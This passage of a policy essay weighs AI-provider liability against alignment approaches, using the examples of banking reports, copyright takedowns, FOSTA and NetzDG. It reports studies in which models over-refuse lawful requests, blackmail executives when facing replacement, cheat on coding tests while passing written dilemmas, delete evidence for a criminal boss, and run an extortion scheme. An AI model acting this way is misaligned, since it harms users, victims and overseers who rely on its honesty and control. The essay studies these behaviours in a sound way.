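- 800 have a 0.25% chance.

Each report costs the bank $100 to prepare, and every unreported case of laundering is eventually discovered, so the bank reports a transaction when the chance of laundering multiplied by the fine is more than $100. The agency has only enough staff to investigate 20 reports, and can't tell which ones the bank found most suspicious.

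| Fine for each unreported case | Transactions reported | Reports that concern real laundering | Cases the agency can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| $10,000 | 200 | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 2.1% | 0.4 |

The largest fine produces fifty times as many reports as the smallest but helps the agency find only a twenty-fifth as many cases. The bank would also have little reason to examine transactions carefully if it reported them all. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of $9,900 would raise the bank's cost per report to $10,000, so even with a $100,000 fine it would report only the 20 most suspicious transactions.

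The result depends on the agency being unable to rank the reports. An agency that could rank them well would lose much less from receiving too many, and might benefit from some of the extra information. The best fine also depends on how much banks already report. If they are hiding obvious cases to keep their customers, a larger fine can help.

Italian evidence suggests that more pressure doesn't always make reports worse. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can criticise careless reports as well as missing ones, whereas the fine in Takáts's model applies only to missing ones. But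 even good reports reduce money laundering only if somebody acts on them, and the study did not measure money laundering itself.

Requiring AI providers to warn the police about their users could cause the same flood of reports, since the largest providers have hundreds of millions of users and each warning costs little.

Employees sometimes know more about a bank's failures than its inspectors do. In *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2021) reviewed several recent cases and considered using money from fines and recovered assets to pay employees who report serious, long-running failures. Such a reward would give employees a reason to bring strong evidence, because a weak report would earn nothing.

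### When banks close lawful customers' accounts

Banks can also avoid liability by refusing whole groups of customers, which is called "de-risking". They often refuse companies that send migrants' wages to their families, because these companies handle many small payments to countries that banks consider risky. When the World Bank surveyed such companies in 2015, 28% of those that responded said they could no longer get banking services. Some of them may have deserved to lose their accounts, and banks also close accounts that earn too little. But a bank that earns a few thousand dollars a year from a small company has little reason to spend more than that on checking whether the company is honest.

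When a company closes, its customers may still send money by paying more to a larger firm or giving cash to somebody who carries it across the border. The authorities can't trace that cash. A refusal can therefore harm lawful users and make criminals harder to find.

A customer whose bank closes their account may never learn why. American law forbids banks to tell customers that they have been reported, because a warning could help a criminal escape. But this leaves an honest customer no chance to explain a payment that looked suspicious. An AI provider that reported a user and closed the account would face a similar choice. Explaining which requests had caused the ban would let an honest adviser prove that his bond was real, but it would also show a swindler what to leave out next time.

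## What did liability do to online services and their users?

Online services resemble AI providers more than bars or audit firms do in two ways. They may have hundreds of millions of users they never meet, and they often leave decisions about those users to software. Legislators have changed the legal risk these services face when users break copyright law, advertise prostitution or post illegal hate speech.

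### Copyright and the takedown notice

In the United States, a website that hosts a pirated film could owe the film's owner damages. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 offers websites a safe harbour, which protects them from liability if they meet certain conditions. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, describe the main procedure:

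1. The copyright owner sends the service a notice identifying the work and the location of the copy.
2. The service quickly removes the copy. A search engine removes its link.
3. The user who posted the material can send a counter-notice.
4. The service restores the material after ten to fourteen days unless the copyright owner has sued.

A service must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and it can lose its protection if it knows about an infringement and does nothing. Courts have generally held that this means knowing about specific pirated copies, not just knowing that piracy is common on the site, though a service can't deliberately avoid finding out. But it doesn't have to search for pirated copies. Congress left that to copyright owners because they know what they own.

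Under this procedure, a service that ignores a valid notice risks damages large enough to ruin a small company, but it risks much less by removing a lawful video. The user can ask for the video back with a counter-notice. If the service ignores the counter-notice, the user has to sue, and many services try to rule out such lawsuits in their terms of use. Someone who sends a false notice owes damages only if they knew it was false. Hamdani's theory predicts that services in this position will remove too much.

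To find out how reliable the notices are, Urban and colleagues randomly sampled more than 108 million removal requests in a public archive. The requests covered six months, and most concerned Google's web search. Law students and the lead researchers checked the sample by hand. In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly didn't match the work it was supposed to copy, which implies about 4.5 million such requests in the archive, with a margin of error from 2 million to 7 million. The reviewers had other doubts about 28.4% of the requests. Some didn't identify the work clearly enough, and others concerned possible fair use, such as parody, which American law allows without the owner's permission.

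Requests to Google's image search were worse, with 70.2% raising serious questions. One person sent more than half of the image search requests, and none of that person's requests was a copyright complaint. Without them, the proportion was 36.8%. Image requests also tended to target blogs, personal websites and social media posts, so a mistake was more likely to remove something an individual had written or made.

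These figures measure doubtful requests, not wrongful removals. Google may have rejected some of the requests, and a court might have upheld others. On the other hand, the sample leaves out anything that services removed with their own filters, without a notice. Google also helped to fund the research, though it didn't see the results before publication. The counter-notice procedure probably corrects few mistakes, since nobody in the samples had used it and the companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed generally called it impractical.

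Automation made it possible to send enormous numbers of notices. TorrentFreak's *Google Asked to Remove 10 Billion “Pirate” Search Results* gives the total for one search engine. Most services in the interviews still received few notices and had people read them. Those that received the most turned to software, and some went further than the law required by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly. Smaller companies worried that such measures would become a standard they could not afford. Kluwer Copyright Blog (2018) points out that automatic removal makes sense for an obvious pirated copy but is harder to justify when someone must judge whether a use is lawful.

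### Did removing copies reduce piracy?

The 1998 act applied to the whole country at once, so we can't compare services with and without the takedown rule. Studies of individual books are more useful. *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016) compared sales of particular titles before and after private companies began protecting them from piracy. Protection raised e-book sales by more than 14%, mostly by stopping casual infringement rather than professional piracy.

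Police raids and court orders are more drastic than liability, but they show what users do when a service disappears. In 2015 Brazilian police closed MegafilmesHD, a pirate streaming site with about 60 million visits a month. In *From Bootleg to Binge* (2025), Danaher, Hersh and Smith followed 2,557 internet users for three months before and after the raid. Users affected by the closure made 20% more visits to rival pirate streaming sites and 6% more to Netflix. The film industry's trade association helps fund the programme behind this research.

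Blocking piracy sites seems to work better when many are blocked. When British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, users mostly found other ways to get pirated material, according to *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*. Danaher and colleagues report that legal viewing increased after later orders blocked 19 sites in 2013 and more than 50 in 2014. Even making pirated material slightly harder to find may help. In an experiment with a custom search engine, described in Technology Policy Institute's *Using Search Results to Fight Piracy*, making pirate links less prominent appeared to reduce infringement.

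A casual pirate has little to gain and may give up when the first link fails. The same may be true of a teenager who asks an AI assistant for a cruel message about a classmate, though probably not of a scammer.

### Sex advertisements and FOSTA

Until 2018, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shielded American websites from most liability for what their users posted, including advertisements for sex. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, removed that shield from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. FOSTA also made it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. An owner faces up to 25 years in prison if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or if the owner recklessly disregards the site's contribution to sex trafficking. People injured by either of these aggravated offences can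 sue for damages.

The market changed before FOSTA became law on 11 April 2018. Craigslist closed its American personals section on 23 March, two days after Congress passed the bill. On 6 April the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, in a case based on money laundering. Craigslist acted as a gatekeeper by withdrawing a service that some users had abused. Backpage was more like an accomplice, since a Senate investigation had found that it knowingly hosted advertisements for trafficking victims.

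Prosecutors made little use of FOSTA in its first three years. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found at least 11 federal criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who controlled such sites. Only one included a charge under FOSTA's aggravated offence. Prosecutors already had racketeering and money-laundering laws that worked. By March 2021 no court had awarded a victim restitution or damages under the aggravated offence, and a judge had dismissed the only civil claim. GAO's Gretta Goodwin said in Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call FOSTA useless, as critics had. A law can also deter people whom nobody prosecutes, as when the Texas bars reacted to lawsuits that the courts had not yet decided.

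In this case, however, most of the advertisements moved to other sites. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compared American cities where Craigslist and Backpage had carried many sex advertisements with cities where they had carried few. By the seventh month after the closures, every 100 advertisements lost from the two sites had led to about 73 new ones elsewhere. More than three quarters of the increase went to foreign sites, beyond the reach of American law. Some owners also moved their sites' registration abroad. Searches for phrases such as "Backpage alternative site" rose sharply, and the replacement sites looked and worked much like the originals.

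Zeng and colleagues found no statistically significant change in trafficking reports, prostitution arrests, murders of women or rapes. Their standard errors allow a rough calculation of how large an effect the study could have missed:

| Outcome | Estimated change after the closures | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sex trafficking cases | 2.5% fall | 26% fall to 41% rise |
| Prostitution arrests | 5.7% rise | 1% fall to 13% rise |
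| Murders of women | 1.6% fall | 19% fall to 26% rise |
| Reported rapes | 2.0% rise | 3% fall to 8% rise |

Zeng and colleagues call these results precise, but the ranges for trafficking and murder are wide enough to include changes that would matter a great deal to policy. The study also covers only nine months after the closures, and reports of trafficking are a poor measure of how much there is.

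This uncertainty matters because opponents of FOSTA had warned that it would endanger sex workers. Advertising online lets them screen clients and work indoors. *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2024) studied what happened when Craigslist introduced its erotic services section in different cities at different times. Zeng and colleagues cite the paper's estimate that murders of women fell by 10% to 17%. *Negotiated Safety?* also associates Backpage with fewer murders of women.

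These findings seem to conflict with the lack of an effect when the sites closed, but the range in the table includes an increase large enough to reverse the earlier fall. The closures may also have changed nothing because sex workers could move their advertising to replacement sites, whereas the earlier studies are about the arrival of online advertising. Another study that Zeng and colleagues cite found that Craigslist's arrival increased prostitution cases by 17.6%, so even if the site made sex work safer, it may also have made it more common.

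The closures also made police work harder. The FBI reported in 2019 that its ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and their traffickers had fallen significantly. Backpage had usually answered legal requests for information, while a request to a foreign site could take months or years. GAO says the effects of FOSTA can't be separated from those of the Backpage seizure, because the two came five days apart. An AI provider that drives scammers to downloaded models could lose evidence in the same way.

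It is unclear how much lawful activity disappeared. Most of the lost advertisements were probably for illegal services, since prostitution is a crime almost everywhere in the United States. But people who only wanted a date also lost Craigslist's personals section. Neither GAO nor Zeng and colleagues estimated how many people this affected.

### Germany's law on hateful posts

Germany threatened social media companies with fines instead of lawsuits by victims. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), passed in 2017, required large networks to delete "obviously illegal" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, as Eurozine's *No freedom to hate* explains. From January 2018, companies faced fines of up to €50 million for systemic failures, according to the Counter Extremism Project, so a broken complaints system was much riskier for them than one missed post.

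The law seems to have reduced hate speech somewhat. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) found that posts became less hateful and posts about refugees less inflammatory. In an earlier version of the study, the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees fell by 4%. The researchers also linked the law to a 1% fall in anti-refugee hate crimes for every standard deviation of exposure, so the effect was larger in places where the law had more to change.

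Both effects are small, but even a small fall in violence may matter a good deal. The hate crime finding is also more informative than a count of deleted posts, because it measures harm to people outside the network. It depends on the assumption that hate crimes in more and less exposed places would otherwise have followed similar trends.

Critics feared that companies would delete lawful opinions to avoid fines. In *Moderating Without Censuring*, two of the researchers, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán, argue that the law reduced hate without harming public debate. Their study found that people used the moderated networks more after the law took effect, which suggests that deletions did not drive many users away. But a network can become more popular while deleting some lawful posts. The German government evaluated the law in 2020 but lacked the data to judge whether companies had made the right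 decisions, according to a page on the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*. The amount of lawful speech lost is therefore unknown.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the German law. A host can still become liable if it knows about illegal material and fails to act quickly, and it still doesn't have to monitor everything that users post. The act also gives users more protection against mistakes, because a host must normally explain why it removed a post and larger platforms must let the user appeal. These explanations could help researchers count wrongful removals. The act's effect on hate may be harder to measure. The Mannheim researchers compared German tweets with Austrian ones when only Germany had changed its law, but the new act covers both countries, along with the rest of the EU.

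### Cutting off the money

Payment companies can stop some illegal sellers without examining each advertisement. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues studied the use of this approach against online sellers of counterfeit software, fake antivirus programs and drugs advertised by spam. These sellers can cheaply replace a blocked email address or website, but they earn nothing if customers can't pay.

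McCoy (2016) describes how brand owners act against sellers of counterfeit goods through payment companies. An investigator for the brand owner makes a test purchase, which reveals the merchant account that receives the money. The brand owner then complains to Visa or MasterCard, which can put pressure on the bank that provides the account. A court doesn't have to find the seller or decide how much harm the payment company caused. Because one bank or processor may serve many sellers, a single complaint can affect more than one website.

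Dishonest payment processors responded by trying to detect and block test purchases while letting real customers pay. They shared lists of suspected investigators and adapted the anti-fraud software that honest shops use. This effort suggests, though only indirectly, that losing accounts hurt them. It doesn't show how far purchases of counterfeit goods fell.

Mann and Belzley suggested that the law could require payment companies to refuse business from parties on a "hot list". A payment company could follow the list without deciding for itself who was breaking the law. But a wrong entry could cut an honest shop off from every major card network, so the owner would need a quick way to correct it.

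Sellers can also look for other ways to be paid. GAO found that sex advertising websites accepted virtual currency and store gift cards as well as bank cards, perhaps because they had trouble keeping their card accounts. Most buyers find these alternatives less convenient, which may be enough to reduce sales. AI providers have less power to obstruct misuse than payment companies do, because a swindler can write letters with a downloaded model without any company's approval.

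### How an assistant differs from a website

A website that receives a complaint usually decides whether to keep or remove material a user has already posted. An AI assistant creates the material, so it can also answer part of a request. It could write the adviser's letter but leave out an unsupported promise of a high return, and add a line telling pensioners to check the adviser's registration. Müller and Schwarz (2025) make a similar suggestion for social media in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*: language models could soften hateful posts, which might distort public debate less than deleting them.

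Partial answers can be better than either helping fully or refusing. In the earlier example, a letter creates $1 of benefit and a fraud causes $10,000 of harm. If one request in 5,000 leads to fraud, writing the full letter has an expected harm of $2, so society does better if the assistant refuses. But a limited letter might keep 80 cents of the benefit and prevent three quarters of the harm. Its expected harm would then be 50 cents, leaving society 30 cents better off than a refusal would.

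A provider that owed full damages might still refuse to write the limited letter. With a 20% share of the benefit, it would earn 16 cents from the letter and expect to pay 50 cents in damages. It would write the letter only if it could charge the user enough to cover the difference. The swindler could also delete the warning and put his false promise back before posting the letters, and then the limited letter would prevent much less than three quarters of the harm.

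Outsiders also find it harder to notice what an assistant has written. A film studio can find a pirated copy on a public website and send a notice before more people download it. The pensioners can't see the swindler's letters until they arrive. If the first recipient complains, the provider might close the account, but it can't recall letters already in the post. Copyright owners can also use software to find further copies of the same film, whereas an assistant can word every letter differently, so a provider that blocked one letter would not automatically recognise the next.

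Urban and colleagues could examine requests to Google because a public archive had collected them. Mistaken refusals by AI assistants are harder to count because when an assistant refuses an honest adviser, usually only the adviser and the provider know. If it gives a weaker answer without saying so, the adviser may not know either. A law that made AI providers liable could also require them to tell users when they limit an answer and to let independent researchers examine a sample of refusals. Without such a sample, legislators would not know how often providers wrongly refuse, just as the German government could not tell in 2020 how often companies had made the wrong decision.

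## Is it enough for an assistant to be faithful to its user?

Liability pressures companies to prevent harm but lets them decide how. Many AI safety researchers start with the model and ask how to build one that tries to do what people want. Even if they succeeded completely, the swindler would still endanger the pensioners, because his assistant would try to do what he wants too.

### What intent alignment covers

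In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a widely used definition of alignment, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property intent alignment. He compared such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants.

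Christiano's definition of alignment depends on what a system tries to do, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its user likes them is aligned but badly informed. He left such mistakes out because he thought they were less urgent and would need different solutions. He was more worried about systems that work against their operators, and his example on a podcast was an AI that wants a lot of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

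The definition mentions only A and H. The pensioners matter to an aligned assistant only if its user cares about them, or if harming them would cause him trouble. An assistant that writes the swindler's letters therefore counts as aligned with him. The definition also doesn't settle who counts as H when a provider, a deployer and a user want different things. Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise and thought "what H wants" needed much more work.

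Intent alignment still protects outsiders in some cases. An honest adviser doesn't want letters that promise a guarantee the assistant made up, so a more faithful assistant would be less likely to write them. Intent alignment also gives companies the control they need to make a model follow any other rule.

### Why a faithful assistant would sometimes break the law

Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, has argued that a capable assistant with no aim except serving its user will sometimes break the law for that user. O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, develop the idea. The argument has five steps:

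1. The law often requires people to do things they would rather not do.
2. A faithful assistant obeys the law only as far as its user wants it to.
3. Some users want to obey only because they fear punishment.
4. A capable assistant can make punishment less likely, for example by dividing a plan into harmless-looking steps, deleting records, hiding the user's money or fabricating evidence.
5. Some crimes that were once too risky become worthwhile for the user, so the assistant commits them.

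Suppose a crime would earn a user $50,000 and the penalty is $500,000. With a human accomplice, who might confess, he has a 20% chance of being caught. His expected penalty is $100,000, which is more than he would gain, so he doesn't commit the crime. If using an AI assistant instead cuts the chance to 5%, his expected penalty falls to $25,000, which is less than he would gain.

O'Keefe adds that even a court order might not stop the assistant. A judge could force the user to tell it to stop, but the user would still want it to continue, and an assistant faithful to his wishes might ignore the instruction. He could then claim to have done all he could. This excuse works only if the assistant follows its user's wishes instead of his instructions, and judges could reject it from people who chose such an assistant.

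The argument proves that a faithful assistant would break the law for some users, but not that it would do so often. Many people obey the law because they respect it, and their assistants would obey it for the same reason. The fourth step is also doubtful for today's commercial assistants. A provider can keep records that neither the user nor the assistant can delete, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used such records to describe scams in detail. But the swindler doesn't need the fourth step, because he is already hard to find and only needs an assistant to write his letters.

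A faithful assistant would take into account any damages its user might have to pay, because the user wants to avoid them, but it would ignore damages that only its provider might pay. Provider liability therefore can't change how such an assistant weighs a crime, though it can discourage companies from offering such assistants.

### Assistants that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and his co-authors call assistants of this kind "AI henchmen". A henchman obeys the law only when that helps its user, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. They propose building law-following AI instead. It would also be loyal to its user but would refuse to do anything illegal, even if nobody would find out.

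One of their scenarios involves criminals who tell an AI agent to extort money from people in an online chat group. A 16-year-old member boasts that his $1,000 of cryptocurrency is now worth more than $100,000. The agent buys data to identify him, fabricates compromising images of him, and threatens to send them to his family and classmates. He pays $90,000. Because the agent carries out each stage, a law-following agent could refuse as soon as the criminals explained what they wanted.

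The law currently gives duties to people and organisations, so strictly speaking an AI system can't break it. O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. They care most about agents obeying criminal law, constitutional law and the basic law of negligence and other civil wrongs. They would not require agents to obey every law, and they accept that an agent might sometimes run a legal risk.

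They think the case is strongest for government. Officials are often immune from lawsuits, and a leader who gives an illegal order now has to find people willing to carry it out. A workforce of obedient machines would remove that obstacle. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say they would prefer private users' agents to follow the law too, but don't insist that it should be compulsory. They reason that the police and the courts can usually deal with private wrongdoers. But the law probably can't reach the pensioners' swindler.

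In a democracy, the law is a more legitimate standard for an assistant to follow than a company's idea of good behaviour, because elected legislators make it. The law is also written down, and courts can settle disagreements about what it means. O'Keefe and colleagues point to early 2024, when Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple. Critics thought Google was imposing its politics.

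The pensioner letters show a gap in the proposal. A typist who types the letters without knowing that the bond is fake normally commits no crime, so an assistant with the same duties as a typist could write them without breaking the law. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that many offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and leave open how to apply such rules to AI. A legislator could require the assistant to make reasonable enquiries first, but the assistant would need some way to check the swindler's answers.

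### Do machines obey more readily than people?

An AI assistant's willingness to help its user do wrong would matter less if human helpers were just as obedient. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested whether they are. In the main game, a participant sees ten die rolls and reports the numbers, earning one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. Participants cheat as much as the game allows when they report ten sixes regardless of the rolls.

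In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to report their die rolls. The researchers gave the instructions to AI models and to 975 other people, who earned more if they followed the instructions. Another experiment used a tax game, in which players declared their earnings and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. People followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the AI models followed about 95% of them in the die game and about 60% in the tax game.

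Models obeyed dishonest instructions even when they were written for humans, and many humans still refused ones written for machines, so the difference didn't come from how people addressed machines. The die game also gave no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. A machine could therefore increase cheating just by agreeing to requests that a human helper would have refused.

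People's honesty also depended on how they gave their orders. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% when they had to write exact rules for a machine, and to about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. The dial let them profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. Users of AI assistants can be vague in the same way. A dishonest sales manager could ask for "the most persuasive letter possible" and let the assistant decide what to exaggerate.

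Warnings worked better when they were specific. In the die game, reminding the models that dishonesty violates fairness had little effect on most of them. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting dice rolls to the end of the user's message worked best. A company can't write a separate ban for every kind of fraud and attach it to the right requests, because it would first have to recognise those requests.

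These experiments used small sums and models that are now old (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Cheating at dice has no obvious victim. The models cheated less in the tax game, where a charity lost money, perhaps because they had learned stronger rules about tax. So the 95% figure probably overstates how often a current assistant would help someone commit a serious fraud.

### Tests of newer models

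More recent tests show large differences between companies, and sometimes between models from the same company. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models to monitor staff messages at an invented bank, protect its profits and obey its chief executive. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, then sends a message saying he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive says the employee has been dealt with permanently and orders the AI to delete the employee's messages.

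Each of the 16 models faced the scenario ten times. Twelve deleted the evidence in at least half of their runs, and the total was 105 of 160 runs. GPT-4.1 obeyed every time, while the later GPT-5.2 always refused and tried to get help for the employee. Claude Sonnet 4 also never obeyed. This was a single, rather theatrical scenario, and some models may have recognised it as a test. But the difference between the two OpenAI models suggests that a company can do a great deal to prevent this kind of obedience.

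Models are less reliable when the harm is less dramatic. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models on choosing a supplier of printer toner. A new environmental rule required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt only stated the rule as a requirement, ten models obeyed it every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same amount the company would save by breaking the rule. Five models still obeyed every time, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only 34% of the time.

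O'Keefe attributes this calculation to henchmen. Across all conditions, including pressure from managers and colleagues, the models followed the rule 43.5% to 89.5% of the time. Most of the 12 models were open-weight, so the results are weaker evidence about the strongest commercial assistants.

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) studied an even more ordinary violation. The researchers asked six AI agents to copy the front pages of popular websites, 1,626 of which prohibited automated copying. Given a plain request, five of the agents almost never refused. When told to ignore the website's terms, Claude Opus 4.6 refused for 99.7% of the websites that prohibited copying, but also for 98.5% of the 269 that did not. It seems to have reacted to the wording of the request without checking whether copying was allowed, so a user who worded a lawful request this way would almost always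 be refused.

The 180 human participants respected the bans about as often as the agents did, and refused lawful copying much more often. The human restraint that Köbis and colleagues found may therefore depend on people seeing an act as wrong, and few people see ignoring a website's terms that way. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) also reports that AI agents tend to put completing a task ahead of copyright law.

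### Could a model only appear to follow the law?

A company might train a model to follow the law and still get one that does so mainly during tests. Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this "performative compliance" in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. The critique accepts that the law could give AI systems duties, and compares such systems to Spanish investment funds, which can be sued although they are not legal persons. But it doubts whether anyone can make a model keep those duties when it has a reason to break them and nobody seems to be watching.

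Hernandez Delgado cites, among other evidence, an experiment in which Anthropic gave 16 models jobs at invented companies. Some blackmailed executives or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, and explicit instructions not to do so reduced this behavior but didn't eliminate it. A newer study, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), found a gap between how models answer written dilemmas and how they act. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas, but when given 120 coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, it cheated in 103 and clearly explained the problem in only 19 of those.

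Claude Opus 5.5 also rejected every shortcut in the dilemmas, but unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, it never cheated on the tasks. An inspector who only asked the two models what they would do would have seen no difference between them, so inspectors have to watch a model work under realistic conditions. The results don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was deliberately hiding anything, and cheating on a coding test isn't a crime.

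Hernandez Delgado also questions whether law is easier to follow than moral values. An assistant that follows only the wording of a rule may look for a legal way to do the same harm, such as praising an investment's one good year and burying the risks in a footnote. To follow the rule's purpose, it has to judge what the rule is meant to protect, which brings back the moral disagreements that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. The objection is fair for borderline cases but much weaker for extortion or an invented bond, where the wording and the purpose lead to the same answer.

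### What companies tell their assistants to do

The leading providers have already rejected pure obedience. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to act like a conscientious professional, who doesn't harm or deceive outsiders on a client's behalf. It absolutely bans a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons, and leaves most other cases to the model's judgement. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to the whole group. The model should therefore refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million is dangerous, and answer others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little harm.

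This is close to the economic comparison between expected harm and benefit. If the model applied it to the pensioner letters, it would estimate how many of the people who want such letters are swindlers, instead of guessing whether this particular user is one.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on ranking instructions. OpenAI's instructions come first, then the deployer's, then the user's. The assistant should do what the user asks unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids it, and OpenAI's rules forbid helping with clearly illegal or harmful acts. A user's stated intention can also turn a harmless question into one the assistant should refuse, as when someone asks where to buy nails and says they are for a bomb.

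The swindler would therefore probably get the same result under either document. If he said the bond was invented, the assistant should refuse. If he said nothing suspicious, it would probably write the letters, perhaps without the promise of an unusually high return. Both documents also discourage the assistant from reporting a user to outsiders on its own initiative. But the documents describe what the companies want, and the experiments show that a model can behave quite differently.

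### The case for loyalty

People may stop asking for advice they badly need if an assistant might refuse or report them. A man who has hidden income from the tax office for three years may want to know how to put it right. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may ask how to hide money and messages from him. Both requests can look like the start of a fraud. Lawyers have only narrow permission to reveal what clients tell them, so that people aren't afraid to ask for advice. Many people can't afford a lawyer, and an AI assistant may be the only adviser they have.

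Loyalty also protects privacy. An assistant that judges each message separately doesn't need to know much about its user. To catch a swindler who spreads a fraud over many messages, a provider would need records that also reveal other users' illnesses, debts and political opinions, and a hacker or a government might obtain those records.

Some laws deserve to be broken. Dozens of countries still criminalize homosexual acts, and a strictly law-following assistant there might refuse to help two men arrange a date. People have often resisted bad laws quietly, by not asking questions or by helping someone escape. If machines did most of the work and obeyed every law, that kind of resistance would be much harder. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that perfect enforcement would be undesirable.

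The most serious objection may be to corporate power. A few companies supply the strongest assistants to more than a billion people. A client turned away by one lawyer can find another with different opinions. But if the few leading providers all train their models to refuse the same request, they have in effect banned the activity for anyone who can't manage it without AI help. Nobody voted for that ban, and the user may have no way to appeal. Liability could make the problem worse by giving all the providers the same reason to be cautious.

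### How strong are these objections?

The need for confidential advice doesn't justify helping with fraud. A lawyer keeps a client's secrets but may not forge documents for him, and an assistant can likewise refuse to help the swindler without telling anyone about him. The man with unpaid taxes wants help with something he has already done, while the swindler wants help with a fraud he is about to commit. Cases like the woman hiding money are harder, because the assistant can't tell from the request which kind of user is asking. Asking why she needs to hide it would do less damage than refusing.

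Privacy is a reason to prefer safeguards that don't require records on users. A model can recognise a plainly fraudulent letter and decline to write it without the provider keeping a file on the customer. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that reliable law-following AI would reduce surveillance, because the government would have less reason to investigate what people's assistants were doing. That seems right for crimes that a single conversation reveals, but when a scammer spreads the work over many conversations, somebody still has to choose between more monitoring and more fraud.

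Unjust laws are a good reason not to make assistants follow every law, but they don't justify complete obedience to users. An assistant that obeyed every user would help a dissident, but it would also help the police hunting him, such as the Chinese unit that Anthropic caught. Requiring assistants to follow only laws against serious harm, such as fraud and violence, avoids many of the worst cases, but not all of them. Governments can call their critics terrorists, and somebody has to decide which country's definition of terrorism counts.

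The worry about corporate power is harder to answer, because a provider is a useful gatekeeper only when users can't easily go elsewhere, which is also when a wrongful refusal hurts them most. Legislators can reduce the problem by defining the forbidden acts in law, which leaves companies less to decide, and by giving users a way to challenge refusals.

The best argument against making assistants purely loyal is that human helpers never were. The law has never required employees to carry out illegal orders, and dishonest employers have always had to worry that their staff might refuse or tell someone. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people refused most instructions to cheat, even though refusing cost them money. Replacing human helpers with obedient machines would remove a safeguard that the law has long assumed.

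### Four ways to handle the pensioner letters

An assistant's duties and its provider's liability lead to different results for the swindler, the honest adviser and the pensioners.

| Approach | What happens to the swindler's request | What the company has to do | Who bears the cost of mistakes | Who decides what is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the user alone | The assistant writes the letters, even if he says the bond is invented | Make the assistant understand and carry out requests | Pensioners | The user |
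| Law-following AI | The assistant refuses if it can tell that the letters are fraudulent | Train it to recognise and refuse illegal acts, and test whether it does | Pensioners if it misses a fraud, advisers if it refuses wrongly | Legislators and courts, as the model understands them |
| The company's own rules | The assistant refuses if the risk seems too high | Write the rules and train the model to follow them | Pensioners and advisers, as with law-following AI | The company |
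| Gatekeeper liability | It depends on the safeguards the company chooses | Choose safeguards and pay for frauds that get through | The company if victims trace the letters to it, otherwise pensioners; advisers still bear wrongful refusals | Courts decide who pays, and the company decides whom to refuse |

Law-following AI and company rules both depend on what the assistant can tell from the conversation, and even a better-trained assistant couldn't tell from it that the bond doesn't exist. A company that expected to pay damages for the fraud would have a reason to check elsewhere, for example by contacting the adviser whose registration number the swindler gave.

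Training is most effective where liability is weaker, because a model can refuse to write the letters, whereas a court can award damages only after somebody has lost money. Training also stays with an open-weight model after its developer can no longer track its use, at least until a user removes the training.

### Why liability and alignment can work together

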